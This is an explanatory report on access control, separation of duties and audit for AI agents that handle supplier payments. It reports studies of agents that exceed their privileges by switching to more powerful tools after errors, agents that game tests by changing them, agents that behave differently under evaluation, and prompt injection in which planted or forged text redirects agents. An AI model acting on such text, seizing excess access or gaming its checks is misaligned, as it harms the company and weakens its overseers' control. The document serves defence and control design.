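Short-term access offers limited protection if it includes every right in the finance department. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software can read a task description and select only the rights the task needs.

The test used an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 according to its risk, so granting all 15 gives an exposure of 31. A role ceiling removed the permissions that a department never uses. A classifier, a small language model trained on 500 labelled tasks, then predicted which permissions each new task required. The table shows the results on 100 further tasks.

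| Arrangement | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a right they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus rules against risky combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The gap between the first two rows is the best evidence so far that permissions fitted to a task can be much narrower than those fitted to a role. After the classifier ran, the average task kept permissions with a weight of about 4.9, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary, while the role ceiling left 22.35.

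But the measure counts every right removed, including those the task needed. The ceiling's extra 0.2 points came entirely from two tasks that lost a necessary right. If the company's agents performed 400 tasks a day and 23 per cent of those tasks lacked a right they needed, 92 would fail or need somebody to restore it. People who handle that many requests a day may soon approve them all.

Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, averaged across permissions. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. No tested setting met both conditions. At the settings Noyan used to compare the two models, the small classifier withheld a necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger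 model working from six examples, withheld a necessary permission in 11 per cent and granted an unnecessary one in 42 per cent.

Part of the difficulty was that some permissions were too broad. The right to read a database accounted for 34 per cent of the weighted unnecessary access, because one permission covered both harmless and confidential records. A finance department has the same problem if one right to "edit suppliers" covers both postal addresses and bank details. Splitting that right in two would help the classifier and a human administrator equally.

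The rules against holding conflicting rights also show why fixed restrictions suit agents badly. They added nothing when the classifier worked. When Noyan removed the classifier, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent but blocked 57 legitimate tasks. In 56 of these, the agent would never have used both rights. A rule that refused one right only after the agent had used the other would have allowed those 56 tasks, though Noyan did not test such a rule.

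The classifier also relies on the description it receives, so if a forger's text gets into that description, the classifier may grant whatever access the false task seems to require. The classifier, like the model that writes Progent's rules, should therefore work from the user's own request, before the agent opens any invoice. The study has a single author, Noyan, and the company, its policy and its tasks were all synthetic, so the percentages may not apply to a real finance department.

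### What narrow rights stop

Noyan measured which rights the software granted but did not test what happened when an agent acted against its task. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, wrote the correct rights for each task by hand and tested what they prevented.

In each of the study's 128 scenarios, which involved files, calendars, email and payments, a model began a legitimate task and then read material containing a malicious instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and sent it to the tools under four arrangements. One used a broad token with no restriction on actions. The other three limited the token to the actions and records the task required, and two of those added extra security checks. Because the request was identical each time, any difference in the result came from the access rules, not from changes in the model's behavior between runs.

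Five small models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading the malicious text, and 2,054 of these were requests for something outside the task. Of those requests, 1,649 succeeded with the broad token and none with the narrow tokens. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, for instance because the request itself did not work, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrow tokens. No arrangement blocked a request that the task permitted.

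The score of zero is unsurprising because a read-only token will block every deletion if the software works properly, a point Hagverdiyev also makes. The study shows that narrow rights contain the damage even after a model has been deceived, but not that a company can write the right permissions for each task, which Noyan's classifier struggled to do. The models tested were also far smaller than those most companies would use.

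Models differed in how often they continued safely after a refusal, either by taking a permitted action or by deciding to use no tool. One did so in all 113 cases, while another did so in only about 54 per cent of its cases. Hagverdiyev did not check whether the agents then finished the job correctly.

Narrow rights do not prevent an agent from repeating a permitted action. In an early trial, an agent with correctly limited rights made the same legitimate payment twice. A later trial added a limit on the number of payments, but no agent reached it, so the study did not show whether such limits work in practice. The argument for them is based on the arithmetic above.

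### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An agent with several permitted ways to do a job may not choose the least powerful. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks to measure this. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa report their finding that 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more power than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary rights and three had broader ones, such as writing directly to a staff database without the usual checks. The first attempts with the ordinary tools failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted an agent as over-privileged if it used a tool with broader rights within five turns while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

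The 30 per cent figure therefore reflects how agents react when something goes wrong more than which tools they choose first. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in another 35 after two ordinary tools had failed.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models. They also tried labelling each tool with its level of power and telling the models to prefer the least powerful tool. The table shows the seven models that appear in both studies.

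| Model | Over-privileged, original study | Over-privileged, repeat | Repeat with instruction and labels | Used a powerful tool at any point, with instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 16.2% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 2.9% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 0.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 1.7% | 57.0% |
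| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

The repeat included four of the six models that had exceeded 30 per cent, and two of them, Llama and DeepSeek, fell well below that level. The two studies ran the models differently, so neither study's figures are fixed properties of the models. The finding that some agents seek excessive power has held up better than the count of six out of eleven.

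The last two columns show that a good score on the main measure can mislead. The measure ignores any use of a powerful tool after an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each of those would have worked on a second attempt. With the labels and the instruction to retry first, DeepSeek almost never used a powerful tool too early, but it still used one eventually in just over half the tasks. Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. Adding the instruction led more of them to finish without a powerful tool. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks completed without one rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent.

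Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used more power than it needed, but with no instruction or labels it completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Priya would probably want this behaviour in an agent that releases payments, though it would be annoying in one that schedules meetings.

General safety training does not replace specific training on privilege. An agent that has learned to reject obviously criminal requests can still use an administrator's tool to correct a postal address. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, one model's refusal rate rose from 21.6 to 85.8 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

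Based on these results, a company should never elevate an agent's access solely because of an error message such as "the bank is temporarily unavailable". The policy program can require the agent to retry with its existing rights, and refer the matter to a person if that fails. Parkinson and Vallati's team likewise regard labels as an easy addition to outside enforcement, not a replacement for it.

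### What the security agencies advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance's chapter on risks begins with privilege and describes in full the scenario mentioned earlier, in which an attacker uses an agent's excessive rights to approve payments and modify contracts.

In one scenario, an agent manages purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To save effort, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker gets in by taking over a minor tool the agent uses, without setting off an alert.

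Several of the agencies' recommendations would interrupt this sequence. The agencies call for just-in-time credentials for privileged or high-impact actions, and for replacing permanent credentials with temporary ones that expire when the job is done. The system should withdraw any additional rights granted for a sub-task as soon as the sub-task ends. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and any authority it passes on should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

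Unlike NIST's older control, the guidance also explicitly applies separation of duties to agents. It suggests distinct roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" (the agent that carries out actions). It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. The evidence on shared blind spots is a reason for caution about relying on several agents alone.

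The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should require human approval before any high-impact action. Releasing money to suppliers is not low-risk, so a company that followed the guidance closely would let an agent prepare the payment run and leave its release to Priya.

The guidance provides no measurements and does not rank its recommendations by how much each one helps. It is mainly useful as a statement of what six government agencies now consider reasonable precautions.

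### Whether existing tools are enough

Security specialists disagree about whether agents need a new kind of access control or just careful use of existing controls. In their guidance, the agencies advise organisations to manage AI within their established security frameworks, but also warn that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents.

The case for existing tools is strong where somebody has failed to use them. GitHub already offers tokens that cover only named projects, and some that expire after an hour. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that a token that could read only the one public project would have prevented the theft of private code. Vaults, short-lived certificates and separate production databases were available before companies began to use agents.

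However, someone still has to decide what each token should allow. In the same GitHub example, the user's next task is to repair some code, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another project. Noyan argues that current just-in-time products grant access to an identity or for a session, without determining which rights the task requires. An administrator who requests access makes that judgement herself. An agent that takes on hundreds of different tasks a day would need a person or a system to make that judgement for each one.

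Whether existing vaults and tokens are adequate depends largely on how varied the work is. A payment run that happens 200 times a year is the same job each time, so an administrator can write its lease once and have ordinary code fill in the day's approved payments. Existing tools can handle this if the company adds a broker that enforces the limits on the number and value of payments.

An agent investigating why a supplier's payments keep bouncing may need the mailbox, the bank's error reports and the supplier's record, and nobody knows which until it starts looking. Noyan's results suggest that software cannot yet predict such needs reliably enough to do so without supervision. The company could let the agent start with a few read permissions and require it to ask a person for each permission to change something. An investigation like this might produce two or three requests, few enough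 for the person to read them properly.

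## Who may change the agent, its tools and its rules

A three-minute lease for three approved payments limits what payment-agent can do, but not what can be done by whoever decides how long leases last, which payments need a human approver and what the agents' instructions contain. That person can redirect every later payment without entering, approving or releasing one. The power to configure an agent is therefore privileged access, even if it includes no access to the bank.

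According to BDO, an employee who can configure workflows, change approval paths, modify tolerance settings or build bots in ordinary automation may create the same weakness as one who holds two conflicting roles. Some of an agent's most powerful settings look like office notes. According to AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*, prompts, configurations and tool permissions together define how an agent behaves.

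| What somebody edits | Example | Effect on later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Treat emailed changes of bank details as confirmed" | The agent no longer asks anyone to phone the supplier |
| Tool list | Adds a bulk upload for supplier records | The agent can change account numbers it could previously only read |
| Approval limit | Rises from $5,000 to $20,000 | Nobody looks at most large payments |
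| Stored memory | A note that Harlow Print has changed banks | The agent treats a forged account number as a known fact |
| Workflow definition | Puts approval after release | The money leaves before anyone reviews the payment |

### Raising the approval limit

Suppose Theo administers the policy gate, which refers any payment above $5,000 to a person. One evening he raises the limit to $20,000. An accomplice, whose firm is on the approved supplier list, then bills the company $18,000 for repairs against an old, still-open purchase order. The paperwork matches, so approval-agent approves the invoice and payment-agent releases the money. Martin would have known that the repairs never took place, but nobody asks him. The next morning, Theo sets the limit back to $5,000.

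The payment's history shows no conflict because Theo performed none of the five steps. Anyone who inspects the limit afterwards finds the correct figure. A cap on the daily total might have stopped a larger theft, but not if Theo could also raise the cap.

A company can treat each new payment limit as a transaction in its own right. One person proposes the exact figure, another approves it, and it takes effect the next working day. Each payment record should also include the version of the rules that applied. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* tells auditors to consider who may modify approval workflows, and whether settings such as limits on transaction amounts are appropriate.

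### Two edits to Grok's prompt

An edit to a prompt can change how a whole service behaves. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

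In May, another unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised extra checks and a 24-hour monitoring team. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but said somebody had circumvented it. Both accounts rely on statements from xAI, which did not say how the employee got round the review.

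Users exposed both edits. In February they found the new instruction in Grok's prompt, which they could read, and in May they posted examples of Grok's odd answers. But nobody outside the company sees a payment agent's prompt, and the only sign of a bad edit may be that the agent asks Martin fewer questions.

A review rule offers little protection if the author of a change can release it without review. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* recommends four stages for every prompt: draft, review, active and archived. The release software should block unapproved prompts so that the rule does not depend on staff remembering it. AWS also advises handling changes to production prompts like changes to any other code, so that a developer proposes a change and colleagues can examine it before it goes live.

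An administrator who can switch off the review requirement in the release software's settings can bypass review. A separate program should regularly compare the live prompt, tools and limits with the approved versions. AWS gives the absence of such checks for "configuration drift" its highest risk rating.

### Six duties and who may combine them

GAO's audit manual lists duties that conflict in any computer system. Programmers should not move their own code into production or have access to live data. Staff who control access rights should not also administer changes to applications or databases. Administrators should not review the log reports. Only the system's business users should be able to start transactions. The following table applies these rules to the payment agents.

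| Duty | Example | Do not combine with |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Draft a new prompt, tool list or limit | Any other duty |
| Review | Read and approve the exact change | Write, audit |
| Deploy | Put the approved change into service | Write, operate, grant access, audit |
| Operate | Ask the agents to pay suppliers | Write, deploy, grant access, audit |
| Grant access | Decide what each account may do | Write, deploy, operate, audit |
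| Audit | Look for improper changes in the logs | Any other duty |

Twelve of the 15 possible pairs of duties conflict. Writing, deploying, operating, granting access and auditing all conflict with each other, so the company needs at least five people. The reviewer can be the person who deploys, operates or grants access. Martin might be a good reviewer of a new approval limit because the money comes from his budget. GAO is stricter on one point, since it also treats authorising a change and implementing it as incompatible.

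If a small company does not have five suitable people, GAO tells auditors to check that somebody properly approved each exception and recorded its effects. Writing and reviewing should be the last duties the company combines, because every other safeguard in the table depends on somebody besides the author having read the change.

### An agent that administers access

Suppose access-agent handles requests such as Ruth's for permission to read delivery records. It cannot make payments, but it can grant any account, including its own, the right to make them. Its effective permissions therefore include every right it can grant.

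A ban on access-agent granting rights to itself has to cover every account it can instruct as well. Otherwise, access-agent could give the payment right to a sub-agent and then tell the sub-agent whom to pay.

The company could instead let an agent grant only rights it already holds. This would stop a sub-agent from gaining rights that access-agent lacks, but access-agent would need the right to release money before it could give that right to payment-agent. An access administrator should not have that right. It is safer to let access-agent draft each change and have ordinary code check it against the separation rules. A person can then approve any grant of a powerful right.

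The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a related failure in which an organisation lets an agent write to almost any file so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. The agent can both install updates and alter audit evidence, and nobody checks whether the person asking is allowed to do either.

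### An agent that writes what it will run

An agent that matches thousands of invoices may work faster if it writes a small program for the job. A reviewer's approval of that program gives little protection if the agent can edit it afterwards. The problem is worse with rules, because an agent that can write and activate the policy gate's rules can give itself an exception.

Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent told to improve a system can raise its score by changing the test, so they want someone other than the agent to hold the specification and the success criteria. If the company lets invoice-agent refine its own prompt, it should keep the test invoices and the pass mark where invoice-agent cannot edit them.

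Their system, L3M, borrows a rule from operating systems, under which a section of memory may be writable or executable but never both. L3M applies the rule to files:

1. A writer edits a file but cannot run it.
2. A gate approves the exact contents and records their hash.
3. An executor runs the file only while its contents match that hash.

A person can serve as the gate. Software developers often keep the commands for building a program in a file called a Makefile. An L3M agent may edit a Makefile, but only a person can approve, or "bless", it. The blessing covers the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and any later edit cancels it. The model cannot add its own arguments when the Makefile runs. A payments company could protect its gate's rules in the same way. Agents could propose a new limit, but the gate would load only the version that a person has blessed.

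In L3M, an agent can start sub-agents and give them some of its rights, but it can never grant rights to itself. If it asks for more rights than it holds, the software refuses the whole request instead of reducing it to the rights the agent has.

L3M separates writing from running only in some cases. A recipe needs no approval if it is of a restricted kind whose commands are all written by L3M itself. Users who want one agent to build a program and another to run it have to set that up. L3M also lets an agent write a small program and use it as a tool after its next restart. The safeguard in that case is a check that the program can use only rights the agent already has.

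An agent may also edit its own copy of its instructions, but only a person can publish them to other agents. A forged invoice could lead an agent to add a bad instruction that it follows in later sessions. The instruction could not widen the agent's rights, but payment-agent already has the right to pay, so it could still make a wrong payment. A company would do better to lock that agent's prompt so that the agent cannot edit it.

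Theo could defeat the whole arrangement because L3M trusts the person who sets the original rights and requires only one person for a blessing. The company still has to separate duties among its staff.

### What L3M's evidence covers

| Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Single checks, such as the ban on granting rights to oneself |
| Argument and software tests | The claim that the checks together confine a malicious program |
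| Measured trials | How much work agents complete, and what review costs |
| Design only | A limit on how much private information may leave, and starting agents on other computers |

The proofs are unusually strong for agent software because they apply to the code that runs. They still depend on trusted parts, including the compiler and the operating system. They also assume that nobody gives the agent a right called "wild", which lets it run commands outside the sandbox. An agent with that right could rewrite its own permissions in one command, and only a review of that command could stop it.

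Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. The agent solved 27.0 per cent of the tasks at least once when it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, and 41.7 per cent when it had a command line and no review. The restricted agent solved about two-thirds as many tasks, but had only 18 successful attempts compared with 34. Claude Code solved 59.5 per cent with its permission checks off, though L3M was an untuned first version.

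When a second model reviewed the command-line calls, success rates hardly changed, but the agent and reviewer together made about 85 per cent more model calls. The two models still disagreed on 2.4 per cent of reviewed calls, which would go to a person. None of these trials included an attack, so they measure the overhead of the restrictions but not how much harm the restrictions prevent.

### A new model behind the same rights

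The supplier of a model can change an agent's behaviour without changing its access rights. In an example from AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management*, a model upgrade changes how an agent interprets "escalate", and support tickets disappear without anyone noticing until users complain. In accounts payable, an agent told to refer "unusual" invoices to Martin might count fewer invoices as unusual after an upgrade. A review of access rights would not detect this, because the rights would be the same.

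For this reason, the company should treat a new model as a change that the supplier has written and the company still has to review and deploy. If the supplier allows it, the company can ask for a fixed version of the model and refuse automatic upgrades. AWS recommends a shadow run, in which the new model handles real cases but its answers take no effect.

Another method is to send the new version a small share of the work first. AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* suggests 5 to 10 per cent. That limits the damage but may be too little work to show whether the new version makes more mistakes. If the company handles 400 invoices a day, 5 per cent is 20 a day, or 100 in a working week. An agent that errs on 2 per cent of invoices would make about two mistakes in those 100. If the new model doubled the error rate, it would make about four, and the difference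 could easily be chance. Running 5,000 past invoices through both models would give about 100 errors for the old one and 200 for the new one, a difference unlikely to be chance.

Test results may still make the new model look better than it is. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An upgrade can also put invoice-agent and approval-agent on the same model, and the company may then have to count them as one party again.

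### When people have to take over

If an upgrade goes wrong, restoring an earlier configuration is often the quickest fix. AWS sets a target of under five minutes for this and advises teams to rehearse it every quarter. Teams should return to a version they have marked as good, because the most recent one may be only an hour old.

A rollback is a configuration change, and it can undo a security fix. If the company closed a loophole in September and its marked version dates from August, the rollback reopens the loophole. AWS also suggests letting a quality alarm start a rollback automatically, so a forger who can make enough invoices fail might be able to trigger one. The company should update the marked version after every security fix and exclude approval limits from automatic rollbacks.

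Sometimes the agents have to stop altogether and people have to make the payments. Any one of several named employees should be able to stop the agents, since stopping them by mistake usually just makes a payment late. Restarting them should take two people.

Emergency access should then let Priya release that day's payments, with the usual time limit and alarm. The separation rules should still apply, so she cannot release a payment she approved. No agent, including access-agent, should be able to use or alter the emergency account. The account must also work without the parts of the system that have failed. For example, if Priya can reach the bank only through the broker, she is locked out whenever the broker is down.

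She also needs practice. Eisenach and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automation leaves human operators with only the hardest cases and little experience of handling them. The quarterly rehearsal should therefore include a manual payment run.

### Control sets for financial firms and cloud workflows

*Access Control and Segregation of Duties*, updated on GitHub in February 2026, sets out controls for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools. It cites American financial regulations but does not come from a regulator. The AWS guidance is for companies that run agents on AWS. AWS has also extended its advice for financial firms to cover agents, and asks firms to apply the same rigour to them as to other cloud infrastructure.

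| | Controls for financial firms | AWS guidance on prompts and workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of people | Four different people create, review, approve and deploy an enterprise agent | Colleagues review prompts, with no list of conflicting duties |
| Enforcement | The approval workflow stops creators from approving their own work | The release software blocks unapproved prompts |
| Administrators | Just-in-time access and quarterly reviews | Rights limited to particular workflows |

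The financial controls are clearer about people, but they have gaps. They require different people to hold four roles, but the platform administrator, who configures the system, is not in one of those roles, so the rule would not necessarily stop Theo. The requirements also depend on whether an agent is for personal, team or enterprise use. A team agent needs only a creator and a different approver. An invoice agent shared by six clerks might count as a team agent, even though it handles more money than many enterprise agents.

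*Access Control and Segregation of Duties* warns that service accounts can bypass role checks based on user group membership, because they may not belong to any group. An agent using such an account could deploy a change that the rules forbid human staff to deploy. The paper suggests reviewing service accounts separately each quarter and never making them system administrators.

AWS's *Implement workflow orchestration security controls* warns against letting anyone with general workflow permissions modify every workflow in an account. It recommends keeping workflow definitions as version-controlled code and quarantining failed runs for investigation. These measures alone don't prevent one developer from both writing and deploying a change.

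A financial firm on AWS could combine the two by assigning four people to each change and using release software that blocks any change without their recorded decisions. It would have to add its own rule for the platform administrator.

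## Records, access reviews and audit

An auditor who arrives in January did not see Martin approve October's payment to Harlow Print or payment-agent release it, so she depends on what the company recorded at the time. A record showing only that the payment went out under a valid account does not prove that different parties entered, approved and released it.

### What each record should contain

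| Field | What the company cannot show without it |
|---|---|
| Transaction | Which payment the step belonged to |
| Step | Whether the party entered, approved or released the payment |
| Agent instance | Which of several running copies acted |
| Person represented | Whether two agents were both working for Ruth |
| Rule version | Whether Theo's $20,000 limit was in force |
| Decision | That the gate refused improper requests |
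| Approver | That an eligible person agreed |
| Exact action | That the payment matched what the approver saw |

An entry for the release of the Harlow Print payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "entry": 88214,
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:01:12Z",
  "transaction": "INV-2291",
  "step": "release",
  "agent_instance": "payment-agent/run-5530",
  "agent_version": "model-3/prompt-12",
  "acting_for": "priya",
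  "rules": "payment-rules-v31",
  "decision": "allow",
  "approval": "AP-0716",
  "approver": "martin",
  "action": {
    "operation": "release_payment",
    "supplier": "Harlow Print",
    "supplier_record_version": 7,
    "account_ending": "4417",
    "amount": 3200
  },
  "request_hash": "b21f...",
  "written_by": "policy-gate",
  "previous_hash": "7c0e..."
}
```

This entry covers only one step, so to check separation of duties, the auditor collects the entries for all five steps and compares the parties responsible for each. The change to the supplier's bank details is not filed under the invoice, so she uses the supplier record's version number to find who last made one.

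*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper from the consultancy Uniqus Consultech, which advises companies on such controls, also recommends including the model, prompt and data versions in each record. If a company finds that version 12 of a prompt makes the agent misread a certain invoice layout, it can then list every payment the agent processed using that version.

The record can also include the agent's explanation, marked as unverified, as it is on Martin's approval screen. Uniqus Consultech does not settle whether a company can ever rely on such an explanation.

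### Making edits to the log visible

A hash chain exposes later changes to a log. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it:

*hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

As a toy example, suppose the log records only amounts, and each entry's hash is the remainder after dividing (amount + 3 × previous hash) by 97. The starting hash is 0.

| Payment | Amount | Hash | Hash if someone changes the first amount to $2,300 |
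|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,200 | 96 | 69 |
| 2 | $4,150 | 73 | 89 |
| 3 | $2,500 | 3 | 51 |

Changing the first amount alters all three hashes. This toy hash is easy to get around because $3,297 leaves the same remainder as $3,200. A real hash covers the whole entry and is long enough that, in practice, nobody can find a different entry with the same hash.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash to match. The company should therefore send the latest hash, perhaps every hour, to a place the log's administrator cannot alter, such as a system the external auditor controls. Any change to older entries would then create a mismatch with the saved hash, though the administrator could still rewrite or delete entries added since the last hash was sent.

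A hash chain preserves false entries along with true ones. If payment-agent could write to its own log, the small print in a forged invoice might lead it to record an approval Martin never gave. The gate and the executor should therefore write the entries through an account the agent cannot use. The agent may keep its own notes, but an auditor should treat them as the agent's claims.

The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Omar can look for gaps by checking that every payment on the bank statement has a release entry. Jing's test showed that simultaneous writes are one cause of gaps. They can also split the chain when two new entries contain the same previous hash. A single program should number the entries and write them one at a time.

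Inaccurate clocks can also make records show events in the wrong order. If Martin approves a payment at 14:00 and the gate releases it at 14:03, but the gate's clock is five minutes slow, the gate will record the release at 13:58, before the approval.

### Reviewing what agents may do

In an ordinary access review, a manager reads a list of each employee's rights and confirms or withdraws them. BDO considers annual reviews necessary but insufficient, because reorganisations, system updates and temporary access can create new conflicts between reviews. For an agent, the reviewer has to examine the tools as well as the list of rights, since a tool such as a bulk upload can allow actions that the list doesn't show.

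The review needs a complete register of agents. KPMG recommends a central inventory that identifies who owns each agent and how risky it is. Uniqus Consultech treats any agent in use but missing from the register as a control gap. Comparing the register with the identities that obtained tokens in the past month can reveal such agents.

Each agent's owner should be a named person with the authority to change or stop it. The register should also give a date when the agent's access expires unless the owner renews it, so that a forgotten agent doesn't keep its access indefinitely.

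The reviewer can start by comparing the rights an agent holds with those it has used:

*rights to question first = rights held − rights used*

Suppose invoice-agent handles 400 invoices on each of 64 working days.

| Right held | Uses in the period | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | 25,600 | Keep |
| Read purchase orders | 25,600 | Keep |
| Edit suppliers' postal addresses | 0 | Withdraw, unless the owner can explain the need |
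| Issue credit notes | 2 | Find out who asked for them |

An agent's use of a right does not prove that it needs the right. The two credit notes might be the only improper things the agent did all quarter. An unused right may also be legitimate, for example if the agent needs it only at year end.

Withdrawing a right has to reach every token that depends on it. Suppose Ruth resigns at 10:05, when she has a token that expires at 11:00. If nobody cancels it, invoice-agent can exchange it at 10:59 for a token that lasts until 11:59. Matching-agent can exchange that one at 11:58 and continue until 12:58, almost three hours after she resigned. The authorisation server can limit this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. To end access immediately, the company also needs a withdrawal procedure:

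1. Mark the agent as withdrawn in the register, so that the authorisation server issues it no more tokens.
2. Have the gate and the broker refuse its requests at once.
3. Follow the record of hand-overs to each sub-agent, and cancel the tokens and leases that came from the withdrawn agent.
4. Delete its keys, its scheduled jobs and any passwords stored in its tools.
5. Try a harmless request with each old credential and confirm that the system refuses it.

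The third step should cancel only the authority that came from the withdrawn agent. If matching-agent also works for Martin, it should keep the tokens it holds on his behalf.

The company has to keep a retired agent's records even after deleting the agent's access. Uniqus Consultech points out that the records may support financial statements the company has already issued, and that it may be impossible to rerun a model its supplier has withdrawn.

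### What American law requires

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's annual report to state management's responsibility for controls over financial reporting and assess how effective those controls were at the end of the financial year (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*).

The company's auditor must also report on that assessment, although PolicyRisk notes exemptions for "emerging growth" companies and smaller ones. The current size threshold is generally a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of $75 million, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*.

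Far fewer companies may soon need the auditor's report. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, proposed requiring it only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion and five years of public reporting. About 81 per cent of reporting companies would be exempt, but those companies make up only about 6.5 per cent of the total float, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. The SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*.

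Georgiev (2026), a law professor, urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form and questioned whether Congress had given the agency the authority to adopt it. Because the exemption concerns the auditor's report, management would still have to assess its own controls.

Auditors who report on these controls must follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. They look for any "material weakness", a deficiency that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement in its accounts. If there is one, the auditor cannot call the controls effective. A material weakness can exist even if no misstatement has occurred, so an agent's ability to approve and release its own payments may be one even if the agent has never used it.

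The word "material" limits what the audit covers. Suppose only errors above about $500,000 would matter to investors. A forged invoice for $3,200 would not affect the auditor's conclusion, so the company could receive a favourable opinion while its agents lost small sums to forgers. But agents can repeat small errors quickly, and 160 such payments would total $512,000.

The PCAOB standard dates from 2007, and AI agents don't fit clearly into its categories of manual and automated controls. Auditors must check that whoever performs a control has the authority and competence to perform it. An agent's token can establish its authority, but its competence has to be judged from measured error rates. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones if the company's general IT controls work, but an agent's answers can vary, as a person's can.

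The PCAOB lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of an automated control instead of repeating it, if the control has not changed since and controls over access and program changes still work. This suits a policy gate written in ordinary code, as long as the auditor also checks the settings the gate uses, such as the approval limit. The approach works poorly for a model, because the supplier may change the model and its answers vary.

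Changing an agent's model late in the financial year can also leave the auditor with too little evidence. If the year ends on 31 December and the company changes invoice-agent's model on 15 December, the auditor has about two weeks of the new model's work to examine. Uniqus Consultech advises companies to avoid model changes around the time they close their accounts.

### What COSO and KPMG add

COSO is a group of five American accounting and auditing bodies. Its general framework for internal control is voluntary, but it matters in audits because the PCAOB tells auditors to use the same recognised framework as management. The model audit report in AS 2201 names COSO's framework as an example.

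On 23 February 2026, COSO released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026), which gives guidance on applying its internal control framework to generative AI, including agents (KPMG, *COSO releases GenAI roadmap*, 2026). The guidance recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. In one example, an agent automatically posts matched transactions when its confidence meets a set threshold. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of the results.

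Under the guidance, a company should keep more evidence the more it relies on the agent. If an agent matches entries to documents and a manager approves them after seeing only its output, the company is relying on the agent. The company should then keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items, the guidance calls this non-reliance, and the company needs less evidence.

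That distinction seems to overstate what sampling achieves. If Omar repeats 5 per cent of the matches, the company still depends on the agent for the other 95 per cent. Emett also recommends comparing the outputs of independent models, but research on shared errors suggests these models may be much less independent than they look.

Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends adjusting human review and separation of duties to the risk of each use. By that reasoning, an agent that drafts reminders to customers needs less separation than one that pays suppliers.

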